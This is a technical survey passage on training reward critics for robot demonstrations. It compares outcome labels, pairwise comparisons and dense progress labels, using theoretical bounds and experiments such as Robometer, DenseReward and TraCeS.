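These labels come from a rule that ranks a successful run ahead of a failed one at every time step. But until the failed run goes wrong, its frames may look just as good, or better if it was moving faster. Sudhakar and colleagues used the same rule to build their test pairs, so the 93.6% partly measures how well the critic reproduces the rule's mistakes. The labels also don't rank successful runs against each other, which a quality critic for Square would need.

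### When scores and comparisons disagree

Labelling the same behaviour in two ways can expose errors. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to score robot videos, and answers to questions about them, from 1 to 5. It also used GPT-5-mini to compare the same items in pairs. In 20.15% of pairs, the item that won the comparison had the lower score.

Their correction, POISE, keeps the comparisons and adjusts the scores to fit them, with the smallest possible squared difference from the original scores. Suppose runs A, B, C and D have scores of 2, 1, 5 and 3, and the comparisons rank them B, D, A, C from worst to best. In that order, the scores are 1, 3, 2 and 5, so D scores higher than A despite ranking below it. POISE replaces both scores with their average, 2.5, and rounds it to 3. The new scores, 1, 3, 3 and 5, no longer contradict any comparison, although D and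 A are now tied.

This removed all reversals from the training data. Wang and colleagues also prove that, if the comparisons are correct, the edited scores before rounding are at least as close to the true scores as the originals. They had some reason to trust comparisons more than scores, because on 1,000 test items their trained model's comparisons correlated with human judgements at 0.55 and its scores at 0.42.

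The main benefit was consistency. The model's scores and comparisons agreed on 71.9% of test pairs, up from 64.8% when it was trained on the uncorrected labels. Its overall performance rose only from 77.1 to 78.0 out of 100, and was 76.6 without an extra stage of reinforcement learning on the edited scores.

If the comparisons are biased, POISE can make correct scores worse. With a rater like Ben, who always prefers the faster run, POISE would change accurate scores to favour speed and remove the contradictions that might have revealed the bias.

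## What theory says about one label per trajectory

Even a correct judgement of a whole trajectory gives no direct information about its individual steps. In theoretical studies, the extra data a learner needs to make up for this ranges from almost none to exponentially more, depending on how the label relates to the steps and which behaviour the data include.

### Each comparison rules out some rewards

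In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues analyse rewards that are weighted sums of features, so learning the reward means finding the weights. Suppose the features are the number of jitters and the number of seconds taken. Demonstration A has 2 jitters and takes 10 seconds, while B has 5 jitters and takes 9 seconds. If the judge prefers A, the weights must satisfy

2w_jitter + 10w_second > 5w_jitter + 9w_second, or w_second > 3w_jitter

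Both weights are negative, so this rules out every reward that penalises a second more than three times as heavily as a jitter. On a graph with one weight on each axis, the comparison eliminates the half-plane on one side of a straight line through the origin.

Brown and colleagues estimate that each random comparison removes about half of the remaining reward functions, so k comparisons leave about 1/2^k of them. Removing 99% therefore takes about seven comparisons (log₂(100) ≈ 6.6). The proof assumes that the comparisons contain no errors, that the pairs are drawn at random from all possible trajectories, and that each new comparison still halves what is left.

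The halving assumption is rough. With two features and cuts at random angles, later cuts often miss the remaining region, so the average share left after k comparisons is 1/(k + 1). Seven comparisons leave an eighth, and getting down to 1% takes 99 comparisons. With many features, each comparison does remove nearly half of the remaining candidates, but this narrows down the direction of the true weights less. For example, the Atari reward network in the D-REX paper computes its output from 64 features. After seven random cuts, a set of weights picked from the remaining 1% or so would typically still point about 86 degrees away from the true weights, compared with 90 degrees for a random guess.

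Brown and colleagues acknowledge that sampling random cuts is infeasible in practice, and real comparisons are less informative than random ones. Many real comparisons are redundant. A ranking of 12 runs orders 66 pairs, but the 11 comparisons between neighbours imply the other 55. With three classes of 50 trajectories, a third of the 7,500 labelled pairs add no information, because "good beats bad" follows from "good beats okay" and "okay beats bad".

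Other comparisons are nearly parallel cuts. For example, if the faster demonstrator always approaches from the left, extra pairs can't show whether the rankings depend on speed or approach direction.

Segment pairs cut from the same trajectories add no new judgements, and a pair that inherits a wrong label can rule out the true reward. With the Bradley-Terry loss, such a pair only makes the true reward less likely. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives a formula for a related problem, in which a learner makes W attempts from the same starting point and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ. These attempts are worth W/(1 + (W − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.2, 500 attempts are worth about five independent ones. The formula doesn't apply directly to segment pairs, but pairs from the same few trajectories probably have a similar limit.

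Rankings still have an advantage over data showing only the best behaviour. A learner trained only on which of three actions is best can give that action a reward of 1 and the other two 0, even if the second-best is nearly as good and the worst is disastrous. Brown and colleagues prove that a complete ranking of policies never leaves more possible reward functions than the best policy alone does. This matters for a quality critic, which has to rank mediocre behaviour as well as recognise the best.

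### When a policy is sure to beat its demonstrator

Brown and colleagues also prove that a policy trained on a learned reward outperforms the demonstrations on average if

J(best) − J(demonstrations) > ε_Φ + 2ε_R/(1 − γ)

J is the expected total of true rewards, discounted by γ per step. ε_R is the learned reward's largest error in any state. ε_Φ measures how differently the trained and best policies behave, as the largest gap between their discounted totals for any one feature. The theorem also requires the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1.

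Suppose γ = 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the largest possible total is 100. If the learned reward is never wrong by more than 0.01, the last term is 2. If it can be wrong by 0.1, the term is 20, and the theorem guarantees nothing for a demonstrator who falls only 15 short of the best policy.

The demonstrator therefore needs room for improvement, and the learned reward must be accurate in every state, including those that no demonstration visits, which rankings can't ensure. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it can fail because of differences in style that don't affect performance. For example, if the features record the direction of approach and the best policy approaches from the left, an equally good policy that approaches from the right can have a large ε_Φ.

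### When one label is nearly as good as many

Most of the theory concerns reinforcement learning, where the aim is to find a good policy. With step labels, the learner receives the reward at each of the H steps in a trajectory, where H is called the horizon. With an outcome label, it receives only the sum of those rewards, possibly with noise.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that outcome labels are nearly as good as step labels for learning from recorded data if the data cover the relevant behaviour. They measure coverage with a coefficient C. For each action in each state, they divide how often a new policy takes it by how often it appears in the data, and C is the largest of these ratios. If the new policy regrips the nut in 30% of attempts and the recorded attempts include this 10% of the time, C is at least 3.

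The data don't need to cover whole trajectories, which would be much harder. Suppose the data were collected by choosing between two actions at random at each of 20 steps, and the new policy always chooses the first. Each of its actions makes up half the data at that step, so C = 2. But its full sequence of actions appears in only about one in a million trajectories (1 in 2^20).

Jia and colleagues show that covering individual steps is enough. Their method finds step rewards whose sums best fit the outcome labels, then passes these rewards to an ordinary learning algorithm. If the true reward is among the candidates and the largest possible total is 1, the error in estimating a policy's value is, up to a constant factor, at most

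H^(3/2) × √(C × ln(M/δ)/n)

with probability 1 − δ, where M is the number of candidate rewards and n the number of trajectories. Keeping the error fixed as H grows therefore takes a number of trajectories proportional to H³. This is a polynomial cost, whereas the cost of covering complete trajectories can grow exponentially.

The proof has to rule out errors that cancel within a trajectory's total. Suppose the learned reward overrates clumsy approaches to the nut but not smooth ones. The totals would stay right only if it also underrated whatever follows a clumsy approach. But the proof assumes that what happens after a state depends only on that state, not on how the robot reached it. Once the gripper is above the nut, smooth and clumsy approaches lead to the same mix of placements, so an error in scoring placements can't cancel one that affects only clumsy approaches. Some totals would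 therefore be wrong, and the error would be detectable from the labels.

Jia and colleagues apply this argument at every step. For any state that appears often in the data, the error accumulated so far must be nearly the same for every route to it. The same holds for the error still to come. A new policy visits the other states at most C times as often as they appear in the data, so most of its totals are also nearly right.

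The theorem guarantees accurate totals but not accurate rewards for individual steps. If a learned reward overrates every approach by 1 and underrates every placement by 1, the errors cancel and every complete attempt gets the right total. The reward would rank complete attempts correctly, but a critic that used it to score segments would be biased towards approaches over placements.

Jia and colleagues extend the result to Bradley-Terry preferences between trajectories, but the error bound gains a factor of Ve^(2V), where V is the largest possible total reward. The exponential part is 7.4 for V = 1 and about 22,000 for V = 5. When totals differ greatly, the judge almost always makes the same choice, which reveals little about the size of the difference. The bound therefore stays polynomial in the horizon only if V doesn't grow with it. The theorem doesn't apply to coarse classes, because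 they lack the inconsistency that the Bradley-Terry model uses to measure differences in total reward.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out more exactly how much more data outcome labels require. With step rewards between 0 and 1 and good coverage, getting within ε of the best policy's total reward takes on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories. Their algorithm achieves this, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. With step labels, the known minimum is on the order of H³/ε². The guarantee for their algorithm also assumes that the candidate functions can represent the true reward and the values the algorithm computes from it.

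For 50 steps and a target within 10% of the maximum total, these formulas give 250,000 trajectories with outcome labels and 5,000 with step labels, ignoring constants. Each of those 5,000 trajectories needs 50 labels, so in this worst-case comparison, outcome labels require more trajectories but the same total number of labels, 250,000.

The minimum of H⁴/ε² trajectories holds even for a chain with two actions per step and deterministic transitions. To see roughly why, suppose the better action at each step is worth δ more, so always choosing the worse one loses Hδ. An outcome label between 0 and H can have noise of order H, so detecting a difference of δ takes about (H/δ)² trajectories. Setting Hδ = ε gives H⁴/ε².

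Having only one label per trajectory would hurt learning less if the label were less noisy. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, studied agents that collect their own data and receive one label for each of m equal segments. When the label is the sum of the segment's rewards, dividing the trajectory into more segments hardly helps. In their model each step adds independent noise, so the noise in the total grows only with the square root of the number of steps H.

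### When one label is much worse

A label that isn't the sum of the rewards can be far less informative. Ren and Xie consider a label that is 1 if every step succeeded and 0 otherwise. They prove that learning from it can take on the order of 2^H trajectories, even when C is at most 2.

The problem resembles opening a combination lock with two options per digit. If the data consist of random attempts at a 20-digit lock, only about one in a million opens it, and each failure rules out just one combination. With 100,000 attempts, Ren and Xie's bound implies that, in the worst case, the learned policy's chance of success is at least 0.20 lower than the best policy's. A label that counted the correct digits would make the problem easy, because attempts with the right first digit would score one point higher on average than attempts with the wrong one.

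Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels can cause a similar problem. Du and colleagues assume that the probability of a thumbs-up is the logistic function of the segment's total reward. They prove that the agent's accumulated losses can grow with a factor of about exp(H × r/(2m)), where r is the largest reward per step and m is the number of labels per trajectory. If H × r = 10, the factor is 148 for one label per trajectory, 12 for two and 2.7 for five. A trajectory with a total of 10 gets a thumbs-up 99.995% of the time, and a small mistake barely changes this. Shorter segments have smaller totals, so each step affects the probability more. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) extends this kind of label to segments whose number and lengths vary between trajectories.

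Emadi considers a success label that depends only on the final state. Each later step shrinks the difference between a good and a bad step t to at most a fraction η of its previous size. The difference starts at Δ², a chi-squared divergence, which measures how easily one can tell two distributions apart. After the remaining H − t steps, at most η^(H−t)Δ² is left in the outcome. Detecting a mistake at step t from outcomes alone therefore takes a number of trajectories that grows exponentially with the number of steps remaining.

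Intermediate labels shorten this distance, because the effect of a mistake has to last only until the next label. The table applies Emadi's formula to a 100-step process with η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and a combined rate of 10% for false alarms and missed mistakes.

| Labels before the final one | Longest gap (steps) | Minimum trajectories for the hardest step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 305,000 |
| 1 | 50 | 1,600 |
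| 3 | 25 | 113 |
| 9 | 10 | 23 |

Spacing labels evenly is best when every step blurs the signal equally. To keep the number of trajectories polynomial in H, the gaps between labels can grow only logarithmically with H, so the number of labels per trajectory must grow at least as fast as H/log H. With the values in the table and only 150 trajectories, a mistake is detectable only if it occurs within about 28 steps of the next label.

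*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a task with only two steps, where the reward is a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of d features. Learning this task from outcome labels can require a number of trajectories exponential in d, while learning it from step labels requires about d²/ε².

*The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis (Guo, 2026), claims a smaller gap for learning to check chains of reasoning. It states that for a chain of n steps, learning from outcome labels takes about n/ln n times as many examples as learning from step labels, or 6.7 times for n = 20. The theorem assumes that different models can reach the same answers through different steps. But the theorem's two error bounds depend on n in the same way, so the ratio doesn't follow from them.

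### Why these results are compatible

The favourable results for outcome labels assume that the label is the sum of the step rewards. Ren and Xie's lock has good coverage but violates this assumption, because its label is the product of the steps' successes. A judge's labels are closer to a sum if the judge weighs all the flaws in a demonstration, and closer to the lock's product if one serious mistake is enough for the judge to call it bad.

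Coverage is the likely obstacle in the two-step task. Chen and colleagues also prove that outcome labels are enough for an agent that collects its own data, and that the amount of data it needs is proportional to H³ and to a measure of how well a single dataset could cover all policies. With two steps, H³ is only 8, so the exponential data requirement probably arises because the task has too many different actions to cover. Emadi likewise attributes the difference from Jia and colleagues' result to C, which grows exponentially with the horizon in long processes where any step can fail.

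The theorems also address different problems. Jia and colleagues estimate how well a policy does overall, whereas Emadi asks whether a particular step was wrong. With the values in the table, a mistake 50 steps before the end changes the probability of success by at most about one percentage point. Overlooking it has little effect on a policy's overall performance, but a quality critic should still detect it. Unlike an automatic success check, a human judge watches the whole recording and can mark it down for an early fumble that isn't visible in the final state, so Emadi's bound doesn't apply to such labels.

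### Coverage with a few demonstrators

Coverage depends on which behaviours the data contain, so recording more of the same behaviours doesn't improve it. If a new operator regrips the nut in 30% of attempts and the training operators do so in 1%, C is at least 30. Under Jia and colleagues' bound, matching the accuracy possible with C = 1 then takes at least 30 times as many trajectories. If the training operators never regrip, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee, however many demonstrations they record.

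A robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so useful coverage depends on which states the critic treats as similar. Ren and Xie mention looser definitions of coverage that account for this. Coverage becomes harder if the state has to include everything that happened before, as it does for a language model that conditions on all earlier text. Jia and colleagues point out that covering a state then means covering the complete trajectory that led to it. The same would be true for a robot if the judge's opinion of each step depended on the whole history.

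The bounds are also far too loose to determine whether a small dataset is large enough. For 150 demonstrations of 185 steps, Jia and colleagues' formula gives an error of about 205 on a scale where the largest total is 1, even with C = 1 and without the logarithm and the constant. The bounds are more useful for showing which assumptions matter.

One of those assumptions is that smooth and clumsy approaches lead to the same mix of placements. It fails when researchers pool demonstrations from a few people, because the same person performs both the approach and the placement. Suppose one operator is clumsy throughout and another is neat throughout. A critic that penalizes only clumsy approaches can fit the labels as well as one that penalizes only clumsy placements, and more demonstrations from these two people won't show which is right. The two critics would give different scores to a new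 operator who approaches clumsily but places the nut neatly.

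## Sparse and dense labels compared in experiments

In theory, learning from only one label per trajectory can be almost as easy as learning from denser labels, or exponentially harder. Experiments can show which is closer to the truth in practice, but most of those described here change the number of trajectories or the model as well as the labels.

Robometer, a general-purpose reward model for robots, provides one of the more direct tests. It is trained on both dense labels, which give the progress at every frame of a successful video, and sparse labels, which indicate only which of two whole videos is better. Liang and colleagues also trained versions without the sparse labels.

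### How Robometer uses both kinds of label

Liang and colleagues collected about 1.06 million trajectories from 21 types of robot and from people. They inflated this count by splitting long recordings from one dataset into skills, which turned 34,098 recordings into 216,911 trajectories. About 140,000 trajectories come from datasets with both good and poor attempts.

In training, the model receives a task instruction and two videos, each reduced to eight frames so that the model can't treat length as a sign of quality. After each frame of the first video, the model predicts how much of the task is done and whether it is complete, based only on the instruction and the frames so far. After both videos, it predicts which one shows the instruction carried out better. Once trained, it can score a single video.

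The training loss is the sum of three parts:

loss = progress loss + success loss + preference loss

For the progress loss, Liang and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins and train the model to put its probability on the two bins nearest the progress label. The success loss measures the model's error in predicting whether the task is complete at each frame, with extra weight on the rarer class. The preference loss is the cross-entropy between the model's choice of video and the correct one.

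Nobody had to judge the pairs individually, because Liang and colleagues built them from existing data in three ways:

- **Different quality:** Both videos show the same task, and the successful one wins. If the dataset includes partial scores, the higher score wins.
- **Different tasks:** The video that matches the instruction wins.
- **Rewinding:** A stretch of a successful video wins against a version in which some or all of it runs backwards.

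Failed attempts get no progress labels, but they can still serve as the less preferred trajectory in a comparison. Comparisons also use recordings whose progress labels are unreliable because the recording continues for an unpredictable time after the task is done. One dataset of such recordings contains 108,118 trajectories.

The training prompt asks which video makes more progress towards the task. That question separates a success from a failure but doesn't clearly favour a smooth success over a clumsy one.

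### What the comparisons added

Liang and colleagues tested the models on recordings from three institutions, in scenes that were not in the training data. The main text reports 976 recordings, but the appendix lists 571. For each task, they ranked failed, suboptimal and successful attempts by each model's predicted progress at the final frame. They also ran a smaller experiment in simulation, training on 1,709 successful demonstrations and testing on new tasks. They trained the last version on 1,929 failed runs as well.

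| Training data and labels | Value-order correlation, unseen scenes | Kendall's tau, unseen scenes | Value-order correlation, simulation | Kendall's tau, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes with progress labels | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Plus comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Plus failed runs | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

The paper reports a tau of 0.66 for the full model on unseen scenes in its text, but 0.64 in its tables. Ignoring ties, a rise in tau from 0.31 to 0.64 means that the share of pairs ordered correctly rises from about 66% to 82%.

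More than half of this gain came before any failed runs were added. The comparisons in the second row need only successful videos, which can be rewound or paired with the wrong instruction. Tau rose at both steps in all six datasets in the unseen-scene test. In simulation, adding comparisons improved the ranking but lowered the value-order correlation, so a researcher who chose between these two versions by that correlation would have picked the one that ranked worse.

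The comparisons affect the ranking only indirectly, because the preference loss trains the output that compares two videos, whereas the tau values come from the progress output. The two outputs share most of the network, so learning to compare videos can also improve the progress predictions. Rewound videos and videos of the wrong task also have progress labels, which fall during the rewind for the former and stay at zero for the latter. If the progress-only version trained without these videos, some of the gain may come from the additional dense labels.

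Liang and colleagues also tried the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with a separate score for each video, and got a tau of only 0.33, about the same as with progress labels alone. They suggest that seeing both videos at once lets the model compare them directly, while separate scores are more sensitive to calibration. The result may not apply to a small critic for a single task, such as the one in Learning to Discern, which learned useful rankings from separate scores.

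Rewinding was the most valuable source of pairs. Removing it lowered tau on unseen scenes from 0.64 to 0.48, while removing pairs from different tasks lowered it to 0.56 and removing pairs of different quality lowered it to 0.59. A rewound video resembles an attempt in which the robot undoes its own work, such as taking the nut back off the peg. It contains no new examples of jitter or a poor grip, so rewinding probably helps more with recognising lost progress than with judging how well a robot moves.

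### Equal training data and trained policies

A rival model, RoboReward, learns from one coarse label per trajectory, a score from 1 to 5. When Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's data, it reached a tau of 0.55 on unseen scenes, compared with 0.50 for the smaller RoboReward model and 0.47 for the larger one. Training on its own, much larger dataset raised Robometer's tau to 0.64. Robometer therefore leads the smaller RoboReward model by about 0.05 when both train on the same data, and by 0.14 when it trains on its own.

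With equal data, Robometer had a higher average than the smaller RoboReward model, but it did better on only two of the six test datasets and worse on the other four. The higher average depends on large gains on two bimanual robots. The result is therefore weak evidence that progress labels and comparisons beat one coarse score per trajectory when both methods have the same recordings.

The differences were larger when Liang and colleagues used the models to train policies. On a physical arm, they trained π₀, a pretrained robot policy, with reinforcement learning for about 40 minutes. The task was to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. Success rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer's rewards and to 55% with RoboReward's. On a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

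Each figure comes from 20 trials. The bowl task had 17 successes against 11, and two equally good policies would differ by at least this much about 8% of the time. The gap on the two-stage task, 14 against 4, is much harder to attribute to chance.

The experiments also used the two reward models to detect when an attempt had succeeded. RoboReward often gave the maximum score to unrelated behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object, which ended attempts early and rewarded the mistake. Robometer has a separate output for success, so part of its advantage may come from ending attempts at the right time rather than from better ranking.

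A simulated experiment isolates the effect of the labels better. Liang and colleagues trained policies on two unseen tasks with each of the three versions in the ablation. Policies learned fastest with the version trained on comparisons and failed runs, needing between a quarter and a half of the experience required with a reward for success alone.

### Dense labels for failed attempts

Robometer does without progress labels for failures, but two other projects generate them automatically.

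In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) divide simulated pick-and-place tasks into five phases: reach, grasp, lift, move and place. They make the robot fail in specific ways. Shifting the grasp target makes the gripper close on air, and turning off collision avoidance makes the arm hit something. Because the simulator records when each event happens, a program can label every step. The label rises until the missed grasp or collision, then declines, and starts rising again if the robot recovers.

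In one category, which concerns quality directly, Fang and colleagues add a little random noise to the joints at every step and score the resulting jittery success lower than a clean one. Progress labels like t/T can't capture this difference. But the designers choose the size of the penalty and, as in D-REX, random noise may not resemble human mistakes.

DenseReward is a vision-language model trained on 27,000 episodes, 12,000 of which were generated this way. On test data, its predictions differed from the labels by 0.08 on average, compared with 0.23 for the next-best model and 0.37 for Robometer. However, this mainly measures how well each model matches DenseReward's labelling rules. Even Qwen3-VL, the general-purpose model from which both DenseReward and Robometer were trained, had a smaller error than Robometer, at 0.29. A critic whose scores were half the labels would have a large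 error but rank every trajectory perfectly. These results therefore don't show that dense labels lead to better rankings.

Fang and colleagues also used the models to choose a simulated gripper's next move from 28 options. Averaged over three objects, DenseReward brought the gripper closest to its target, with a minimum distance of 0.229 against 0.267 for the next-best model. The smaller RoboReward model did better than DenseReward on one of the objects, a can. In reinforcement learning on a set of simulated tasks, adding DenseReward's scores to the usual reward for success gave competitive or better results.

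Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFailAtlas*, collected failures that happened naturally. They recorded 124,354 attempts by a pretrained policy in two simulators, 69% of which failed. For 29,500 of these, a general-purpose AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, identified the steps completed at up to 16 moments. A program then calculated the progress label:

progress = (1/P) × (sum over the P phases of completed steps/total steps)

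For example, the task of handing a block from one arm to the other and placing it has four phases. If the robot has finished the first two phases and one of the two steps in the third, progress is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.625. Progress falls if dropping the block undoes completed steps.

Zhao and colleagues trained one model on 23,608 trajectories with both progress labels and a success label at the end, and another on 118,354 trajectories with only the success label. The models predicted success with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures) of 97.7% and 98.2% respectively. The larger dataset had five times as many trajectories but less than a third as many labels, about 118,000 against 395,000. For predicting success, the larger dataset with one label per trajectory was therefore at least as useful as the smaller one with many.

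The comparison has two gaps. It doesn't include a model trained only on the smaller set's success labels. Such a model would show how much the progress labels contributed. The comparison also tests success prediction, for which the simulator generates correct labels automatically. Only the model trained on progress labels learned to estimate progress, with an average error of 0.09.

### Denser rewards are not always more informative

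In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve policies for five simulated tasks, starting from an average success rate of 38.0%. The rate rose to 40.8% with the simulator's reward for success and to 40.0% with a dense reward based on changes in predicted progress. It reached 50.6% when they also subtracted penalties for predicted failures, such as a slipping grasp or an unmet condition at the end.

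This pattern may arise partly because changes in progress cancel out, like the additions to the reward in Müller and Kudenko's method. If progress goes from 0 to 0.5, falls to 0.2 after a slip and then rises to 1, the changes are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.8. They sum to 1, as they would without the slip, whereas a failure penalty lowers the total.

The failure labels required much more detailed annotation, covering 36 types of failure and 15 kinds of unmet condition. On a sample that people also annotated, two human reviewers agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, while the AI-generated labels matched the final human labels 82.2% of the time. The reward model reproduced the failure types and unmet conditions with F1 scores above 0.93 (the F1 score combines missed and false detections). But the test labels came from the same annotation process as the training labels, so the model may have learned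 some of that process's mistakes.

### A label at the end or at several checkpoints

Judging the behaviour at a few checkpoints falls between giving one label per trajectory and labelling every step. Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) studied this option in *TraCeS*, for safety constraints that the learner has to infer. In one set of tasks, simulated robots should run as fast as possible but may break a speed limit on at most 25 of 1,000 steps. The learner is not told the speed limit or the number 25, only whether the behaviour up to a checkpoint is still acceptable.

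The method splits this judgement among the steps by modelling the probability that the robot has not yet broken the rule as a product:

P(still acceptable) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Each factor lies between 0 and 1. With factors of 1, 0.99, 0.4 and 1, the probability is about 0.40, and the third step accounts for nearly all of the drop below 1. Training adjusts the factors so that their products match the labels. Policy training then uses the negative logarithm of each factor as a penalty for that step.

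Low and colleagues varied the distance between checkpoints while keeping the number of labelled trajectories at 1,000. In a separate test, they used 5,000 trajectories, each with a single label at the end. The table shows the average number of steps that exceeded the speed limit of 25.

| Simulated robot | Label every 20 steps | Every 40 steps | Every 100 steps | End only, 5,000 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
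| Ant | 16.3 | 14.3 | 14.0 | 16.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 21.3 | 28.3 | 22.6 | 50.8 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 24.5 | 26.3 | not reported |
| Walker2d | 22.6 | 29.6 | 28.0 | not reported |

All four robots stayed within the limit on average with a label every 20 steps, but only two did with wider spacing. The effect depended strongly on the task. With fewer labels, Ant did at least as well and ran faster, while Walker2d broke the limit more often and earned less reward. HalfCheetah's results varied widely across training runs when it had only end labels, with a standard deviation of 51.6.

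At first sight, the checkpoint labels seem to cost much more. One trajectory of 1,000 steps has 50 checkpoints, so 1,000 trajectories have up to 50,000 labels, ten times the number in the end-only test. But once a robot has broken the rule, it can't undo the violation, and every later label is the same. The 50 labels can form only 51 patterns, which carry at most log₂(51) ≈ 5.7 bits. In total, the checkpoint labels therefore supply at most 5,700 bits, against 5,000 for the end-only labels. (These counts leave out the labelled trajectories that Low and colleagues normally use to pretrain the model.)

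A human judge could provide this information by marking the moment when the behaviour became unacceptable, instead of answering 50 questions. This shortcut assumes that the behaviour stays unacceptable from then on, as it does after a nut is dropped. That assumption is less convincing for quality, because a judge who saw a poor grip at the start may still rate the demonstration highly if the operator corrects it neatly.

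The method also worked to some extent with real human judgements. One annotator labelled 100 trajectories for each of three training runs, marking whether HalfCheetah fell within 150 steps. The resulting policies stayed upright in 67% of tests, compared with 50% and 33% for two other methods. With 30 tests per method, these differences are only suggestive.

### Step labels for language models

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) compares dense and sparse labels for training language models to check solutions to mathematics problems. The dense labels mark each step of a solution as right or wrong, while the sparse outcome labels cover only the final answer. Models trained on step labels performed better at every data size tested.

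One likely reason is that an outcome label doesn't show where a mistake is. It also marks bad reasoning as good if two mistakes cancel out or a guess happens to be right.

But the experiment compared equal numbers of solutions, not equal amounts of labelling work, and each solution has many steps to check. Also, an algebraic step is usually either valid or not, whereas a robot's movement can be hard to judge out of context. For agents that work through text, the replay test in *TrajEvolve* can supply step labels without a human judge.

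### Choosing what to label

Comparing every pair of Square demonstrations would take far too long, but a critic can learn more from a small number of judgements if the pairs are informative. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) choose each pair by how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the critic's parameters.

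To see how this works, suppose two critics fit the existing labels equally well. For one new pair, both give A a 50% chance of winning. The answer is hard to predict, but it wouldn't help to decide between the critics. For another pair, one critic gives A a 95% chance and the other gives it 5%. The average prediction is again 50%, but now the answer is very informative. The expected gain is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions:

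gain = H(0.5) − ½[H(0.95) + H(0.05)] = 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits

Here H is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer, in bits. The gain from the first pair is zero. A rule that picked the pairs with the least certain average prediction wouldn't distinguish between the two pairs.

The calculation requires a range of plausible critics, and training many separate networks is slow. Zhou and Biyik instead keep one network and track the uncertainty in a small number of directions in which its weights can vary. Fully describing the uncertainty in 10,000 weights would take a table of 100 million numbers, whereas 100 directions take only 10,000 numbers. An extended Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate as noisy measurements arrive, revises the description after each answer. The method can then generate any number of plausible critics.

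On standard continuous-control benchmarks, it needed no more comparisons than four other ways of estimating uncertainty, and sometimes fewer. It was also much faster. The policies trained with its reward models were competitive with those from the other methods, so it improved efficiency more than final behaviour.

Choosing which whole trajectories to label can also help, though not always. Low and colleagues pick those whose estimated total cost is most uncertain relative to its average. With 1,000 labelled trajectories, this method kept the average cost within the limit on all 12 tasks, while random selection did so on ten. Random selection led to lower costs on several of those ten.

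Labels also have to be divided among tasks. Zhao and colleagues trained reward models on 4,739 trajectories drawn from 10, 25 or 50 tasks. Increasing the number of training tasks from 10 to 50 reduced the average error in predicted progress across all 50 tasks from 0.18 to 0.13, but raised it on the original 10 tasks from 0.12 to 0.14. Spreading labels across many tasks is therefore better for a general critic, while a critic for one task benefits from concentrating them.

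### Accuracy per hour of labelling

These experiments mostly fix the number of trajectories or labels, not the hours of human work, so accuracy per hour has to be estimated from the few measurements of time.

Progress labels for successful videos take almost no manual work, and most of it is correcting for operators who keep recording after finishing the task. Liang and colleagues viewed ten recordings from each data source and marked where the task ended, which took no more than two minutes per source. They list end points for 36 sources, so the marking took at most 72 minutes for a dataset of about a million trajectories. That total excludes the work others had already done to record the attempts and label many of them as successes or failures.

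The retry labels in *Beyond Monotonic Progress* come closer to giving accuracy per hour of labeling. Each trajectory takes 43 seconds to label, so the 120 training trajectories would take about 86 minutes. These labels raised the share of retries detected from at most 33% to 74%.

Viewing time gives a rough lower limit on the labeling time for coarse classes and full rankings. At 20 steps per second, the 300 Square demonstrations last 67 minutes in total. A judge who watches each one once and sorts them into three classes of 100 supplies about 467 bits, or roughly 420 bits per hour. A full ranking supplies 2,041 bits but needs at least that many comparisons. Even if the judge watches the two videos in each comparison side by side, this takes about 7.6 hours, or 270 bits per hour.

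By this estimate, sorting into classes yields about 1.5 times as much information per hour, and the researcher has usable labels after little more than an hour. The advantage shrinks if the judge has to rewatch demonstrations to keep the standard for "good" consistent. More information doesn't guarantee a better critic. If all 300 demonstrations come from the same six operators, another hour of labelling may be less useful than an hour recording and judging a new operator.

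## Judging unseen demonstrators, styles and robots

Researchers mostly want a critic to score recordings that nobody has judged, which often come from people, robots or situations missing from its training data. These recordings can be new in at least four ways, and for each, the critic's scores must depend on some differences between recordings but not on others.

| What is new | What the critic must ignore | What it must still notice |
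|---|---|---|
| The person, working in a familiar style | Personal habits, such as where the arm rests between movements | Missed grips, hesitation and wasted movement |
| The style, with equal quality | The direction of approach or the order of interchangeable steps | Familiar flaws within the new style |
| The robot or the camera | The arm's shape, its normal speed, the colours and the viewing angle | Whether the movement is good for that robot |
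| The kind of failure | Signs of progress that continue despite the mistake | Damage, spills and collisions, even if no training example shows them |

A new style and a new kind of failure both look unfamiliar, but the critic should penalise only the failure. If it gives low scores to anything unusual, it will catch an operator who knocks over a bowl but also penalise one who approaches the nut from an unexpected side. Ignoring anything unusual would spare the second operator but miss the first one's failure. The critic has to learn which differences matter, and the training labels often don't contain that information.

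Real tests usually mix these changes. Kuhar and colleagues tested Learning to Discern on unseen operators with only one new person in each class, so skill and personal habits changed together.

### Recognising the person instead of the quality

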